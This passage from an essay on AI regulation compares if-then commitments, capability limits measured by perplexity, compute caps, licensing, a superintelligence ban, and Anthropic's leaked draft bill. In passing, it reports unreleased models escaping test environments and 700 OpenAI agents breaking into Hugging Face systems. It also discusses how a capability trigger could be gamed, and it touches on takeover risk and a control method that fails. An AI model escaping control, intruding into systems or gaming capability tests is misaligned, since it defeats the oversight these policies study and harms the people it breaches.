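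Choosing whom to regulate still leaves open how strictly to regulate them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach could support anything from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face, and that they may disagree with each other about which is right.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a safeguard agreed in advance that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Two examples are the astronomers' rule for warning the world about asteroids and the proposal by Bengio and colleagues for strict requirements that begin when AI reaches certain capabilities. If AGI is far off, the condition is not met and companies lose very little.

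The condition that triggers a safeguard has to be met early enough for the safeguard to work. Suppose a government promises that once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, developers must move it to a data centre secure against foreign spies. If the centre takes two years to build and someone steals the model six months after the ability appears, the promise is useless. The government can set an earlier condition, or it can have the centre built in advance and use the condition only to determine when developers must move models there. Either option makes the commitment more expensive than it first looks.

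Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if the law penalises a developer when it discovers a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. An if-then law must therefore require developers to test their models, preferably with outsiders doing some of the testing. They add that dangerous behaviour may first appear during training, when it is hardest to assess.

Several developers have made such commitments voluntarily. Anthropic's 2023 commitment included a promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision,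 according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

One company's record is not much evidence, but it fits what we would expect from competition. Anthropic could adopt stricter protections and keep selling its model, while a pause would have allowed its competitors to move ahead, perhaps without making anyone safer. Voluntary commitments are therefore probably most useful for safeguards that a company can adopt alone without falling behind. They can also serve as drafts for legislation, since a company that has tried a rule can tell lawmakers which parts make sense.

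SB 53 would not have kept the pause commitment in place, because it lets a developer choose what its plan says. The developer must follow the plan it publishes, but it can change the plan as long as it explains any important change within 30 days. For a pause commitment to last, a legislature would have to set the condition for pausing and apply it to every competitor.

### Agreeing on a limit

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in 2026, after several unreleased models escaped their test environments. In the best-known case, 700 OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed more specifically that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they be required to show adequate safeguards before passing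 each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability for every word that might come next. (In practice it works with fragments of words.) If it gave the words that really came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

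$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. The model was about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a single number that takes little compute to measure and that a developer can track during training. It has also tended to fall as models have become more capable.

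Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A developer near the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and keep improving its other abilities. It could also make the model slightly worse at predicting the passages used in the test.

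Compute thresholds had much the same problem when reasoning models appeared. A simple number is easy to agree on, but once it has legal or commercial consequences, companies have a reason to find capabilities that it doesn't measure. A broad set of secret tests would be harder to game, but someone would have to choose the tests, keep them secret and decide how to combine the results. Perplexity also has no obvious link to human ability. Language models already predict text better than people do, but we can't infer from this how far ahead they are at running a company or deceiving a tester.

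Kaplan's objections are persuasive against using perplexity as the only trigger, but less so against using it as one of several triggers or to decide which models deserve a closer look. He published the figures even though his employer competes with OpenAI, so other researchers can start to check how well perplexity tracks what models can do.

The agreement would also need someone to enforce it. Winter and Bullock point out that a group of companies cannot legally force a breakaway member to obey. They suggest making clear that companies may share safety information without breaking competition law. An agreement to hold back products might need more explicit permission, since competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements.

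### Licences, liability and caps

Licensing requires more knowledge than any of these measures, because an authority has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) combines licensing with limits on computing and stricter liability. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would treat a self-driving car more leniently because it is narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions more leniently because it is not very autonomous.

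His plan has four parts:

- Developers would report the computing they use to train and run their largest models.
- Governments would cap that computing at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations a second. The total is about 300 times what DeepSeek used to train V3.
- Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties would pay for any harm, even if nobody could show that they had been careless. They could escape this by proving that a system was limited or controllable.
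- More capable systems would need licences. At the lowest level a developer would only notify the authorities, but at the highest it would have to give numerical guarantees of safety before building the system.

Liability could begin soonest, because courts already hold companies responsible for some kinds of harm and would not need detailed safety standards. Aguirre would also let judges halt work that was clearly endangering the public, because compensation after a catastrophe would come too late.

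Enforcing the caps would rely partly on the chips. Advanced AI chips can contain secret keys, as phones do, so a regulator could require a chip to get fresh permission periodically to keep working. The regulator could also check a chip's location. If the chip returns a signed message within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the server that contacted it, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Only a few companies make such chips, so the rule would be easier to enforce than a limit on software.

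Aguirre acknowledges the drawbacks. As with any compute threshold, better training methods would force governments to keep lowering the threshold until they were restricting fairly ordinary computers. People would also object to the surveillance. A remote switch for the world's AI chips would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, although Aguirre notes that the switch could require signatures from several authorities.

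Aguirre thinks people would lose little in the meantime, because controllable tools can provide most of what they want from AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did. It is a good example for biology, but many people want a general assistant and would lose something if its development stopped. Aguirre says that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits of superintelligence if it came later, but this excludes people who die before then of diseases it could have cured. He accepts that slower medical progress is "a real cost".

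### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably. Its supporters ranged from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

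Tegmark defended the statement against Ball in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, on Liron Shapira's podcast. Ball first objected that nobody could write the definition of "superintelligence" that a ban would need. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and would outperform any person at coding and legal reasoning. He thought it could do this without being dangerous, yet a ban might easily cover it. He also argued that researchers cannot find out whether such a system is safe without building at least parts of it. If the ban exempted approved researchers, he said, they would have a monopoly, which worried him more than an AI takeover.

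Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence and could instead require developers to show, before getting permission, that a system would not help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system and not a ban. Tegmark largely agreed, comparing it to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

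Tegmark's favourite example was thalidomide, which he said had harmed over a hundred thousand American babies. In fact, very few of the victims were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, because it shows a regulator preventing harm by demanding evidence of safety before anyone had proved the danger.

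Ball doubted that the comparison worked. Aviation regulators check that a plane's engines, metals and procedures meet standards that engineers have developed over decades. They don't ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. No such standards exist for a system that can do almost anything. He also thinks the FDA shows how early assumptions become fixed. Its large trials measure how well a drug works on average, and an industry has grown up around them, but researchers now think many cancers need treatments designed for one patient.

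Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%. He cited a paper in which he and three students calculated that one popular control method would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That result is a reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show whether someone will find a better one or whether anyone will build the system it is meant to control.

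Yet Ball and Tegmark came close to agreeing on policy. Ball said he would not worry much about the result if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would worry if unions and other interest groups voted on whether it might eliminate jobs. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a good numerical case that a model would not overthrow the government. A licence limited to that question would address much of Ball's objection about scope.

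A narrow licence would not solve the problem of proof. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a very capable AI will seize power, so a developer could not make an honest numerical case even for a harmless system. The licence would in effect be a ban if the regulator insisted on such a case, and would offer little protection if the regulator accepted the company's best guess. Tegmark is content with a ban because he thinks society can wait for superintelligence, but Ball rejects it because he thinks the wait would do more harm than the risk. A narrow licence is better than a broad one, but its effect would depend on what the regulator did while nobody could calculate the risk.

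If superintelligence is far away, a well-drafted ban on it would not stop anyone from doing anything they could otherwise do, whereas a licensing office would delay every product it covered. Drafting the ban well would be hard, and so would finding out whether a foreign government was secretly breaking it.

### Who has to prove the danger

A bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress shows how much a licence or a blocking power depends on its details. In June the company had said it was time to go "beyond transparency", and that state laws should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous (Quartz, 2026). Politico published the company's confidential draft on 16 October.

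Anthropic's leaked draft bill let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the figures match those in California's SB 53. But SB 53 uses them to help determine what a company must disclose, while the draft would use them to determine what the government may block.

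The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or of the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft bill did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

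Suppose testers agree that a model has a 5% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within the next two years. That is 500 deaths on average, ten times the number that counts as a catastrophe under both Tegmark's system and Anthropic's draft. Under Tegmark's system, the developer could not release the model, because it could not show that the danger was small enough. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose in court on the same evidence, because it would be hard to convince a judge that a 5% chance spread over two years was imminent.

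Waiting until an attack is imminent is a particular problem with AI, because by then the attacker may already have what they need from the model, or a copy of the model itself.

After the June order against its models, Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, because a judge who had to hear the government's reasons could have protected it from an arbitrary order. The draft would also have barred every other official and agency from suspending a model. But a rule can require evidence without requiring proof that disaster is close. Congress could let officials suspend a model for two weeks on reasonable suspicion, then make them justify any extension in court. The public would get quick protection, and a company facing a baseless order would lose days instead of months.

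The draft also had weak rules for the evaluators who would examine the models. They could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assessed, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set standards for evaluators and license them. Even proposals for private regulation, including Ball's, usually rely on a competent public office to do this.

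Hashim found improvements on the FRONTIER Act in the draft, including stronger provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. But the draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, and it would have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Correcting it later would therefore have required another act of Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023. A time limit on overriding state laws would reduce that danger. The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

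After the criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### How the measures compare

The table lists the measures roughly in order of how much a government would need to know before they could work.

| Measure | What a government must know first | How easily it can be undone | Cost if AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring experts and testing models | Very little | Easily, by cutting the budget | Public money |
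| Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Which incidents are serious | Fairly easily, though a legislature must act | Paperwork, minor for large companies |
| Security standards for model weights | How thieves might get in | Easily while the standards are voluntary | Some spending, useful against ordinary spies too |
| Entity-based duties | Which companies are at the frontier | Depends on the duties | Low for disclosure, high for constant inspection |
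| If-then commitments | A warning sign that someone can measure in time | Easily before the condition is met | Little beyond preparing the safeguard |
| Agreed capability limits | A measure that is hard to game | Easily, since companies can walk away | Little until models reach the limit |
| Strict liability for the most dangerous systems | Which systems to cover, but not how they will fail | Fairly easily for future harm | Insurance, and caution about harmless systems |
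| Caps on computing | How computing relates to danger | Easy to change the number, harder to remove controls from chips | The benefits of larger models |
| Licensing before release | How to show that a model is safe enough | With difficulty, once an agency and an industry depend on it | A delay to every model covered |
| A ban on superintelligence | A workable definition and a way to catch violations abroad | With difficulty, if a treaty is involved | Almost nothing if the definition is narrow, a great deal if it covers useful systems |
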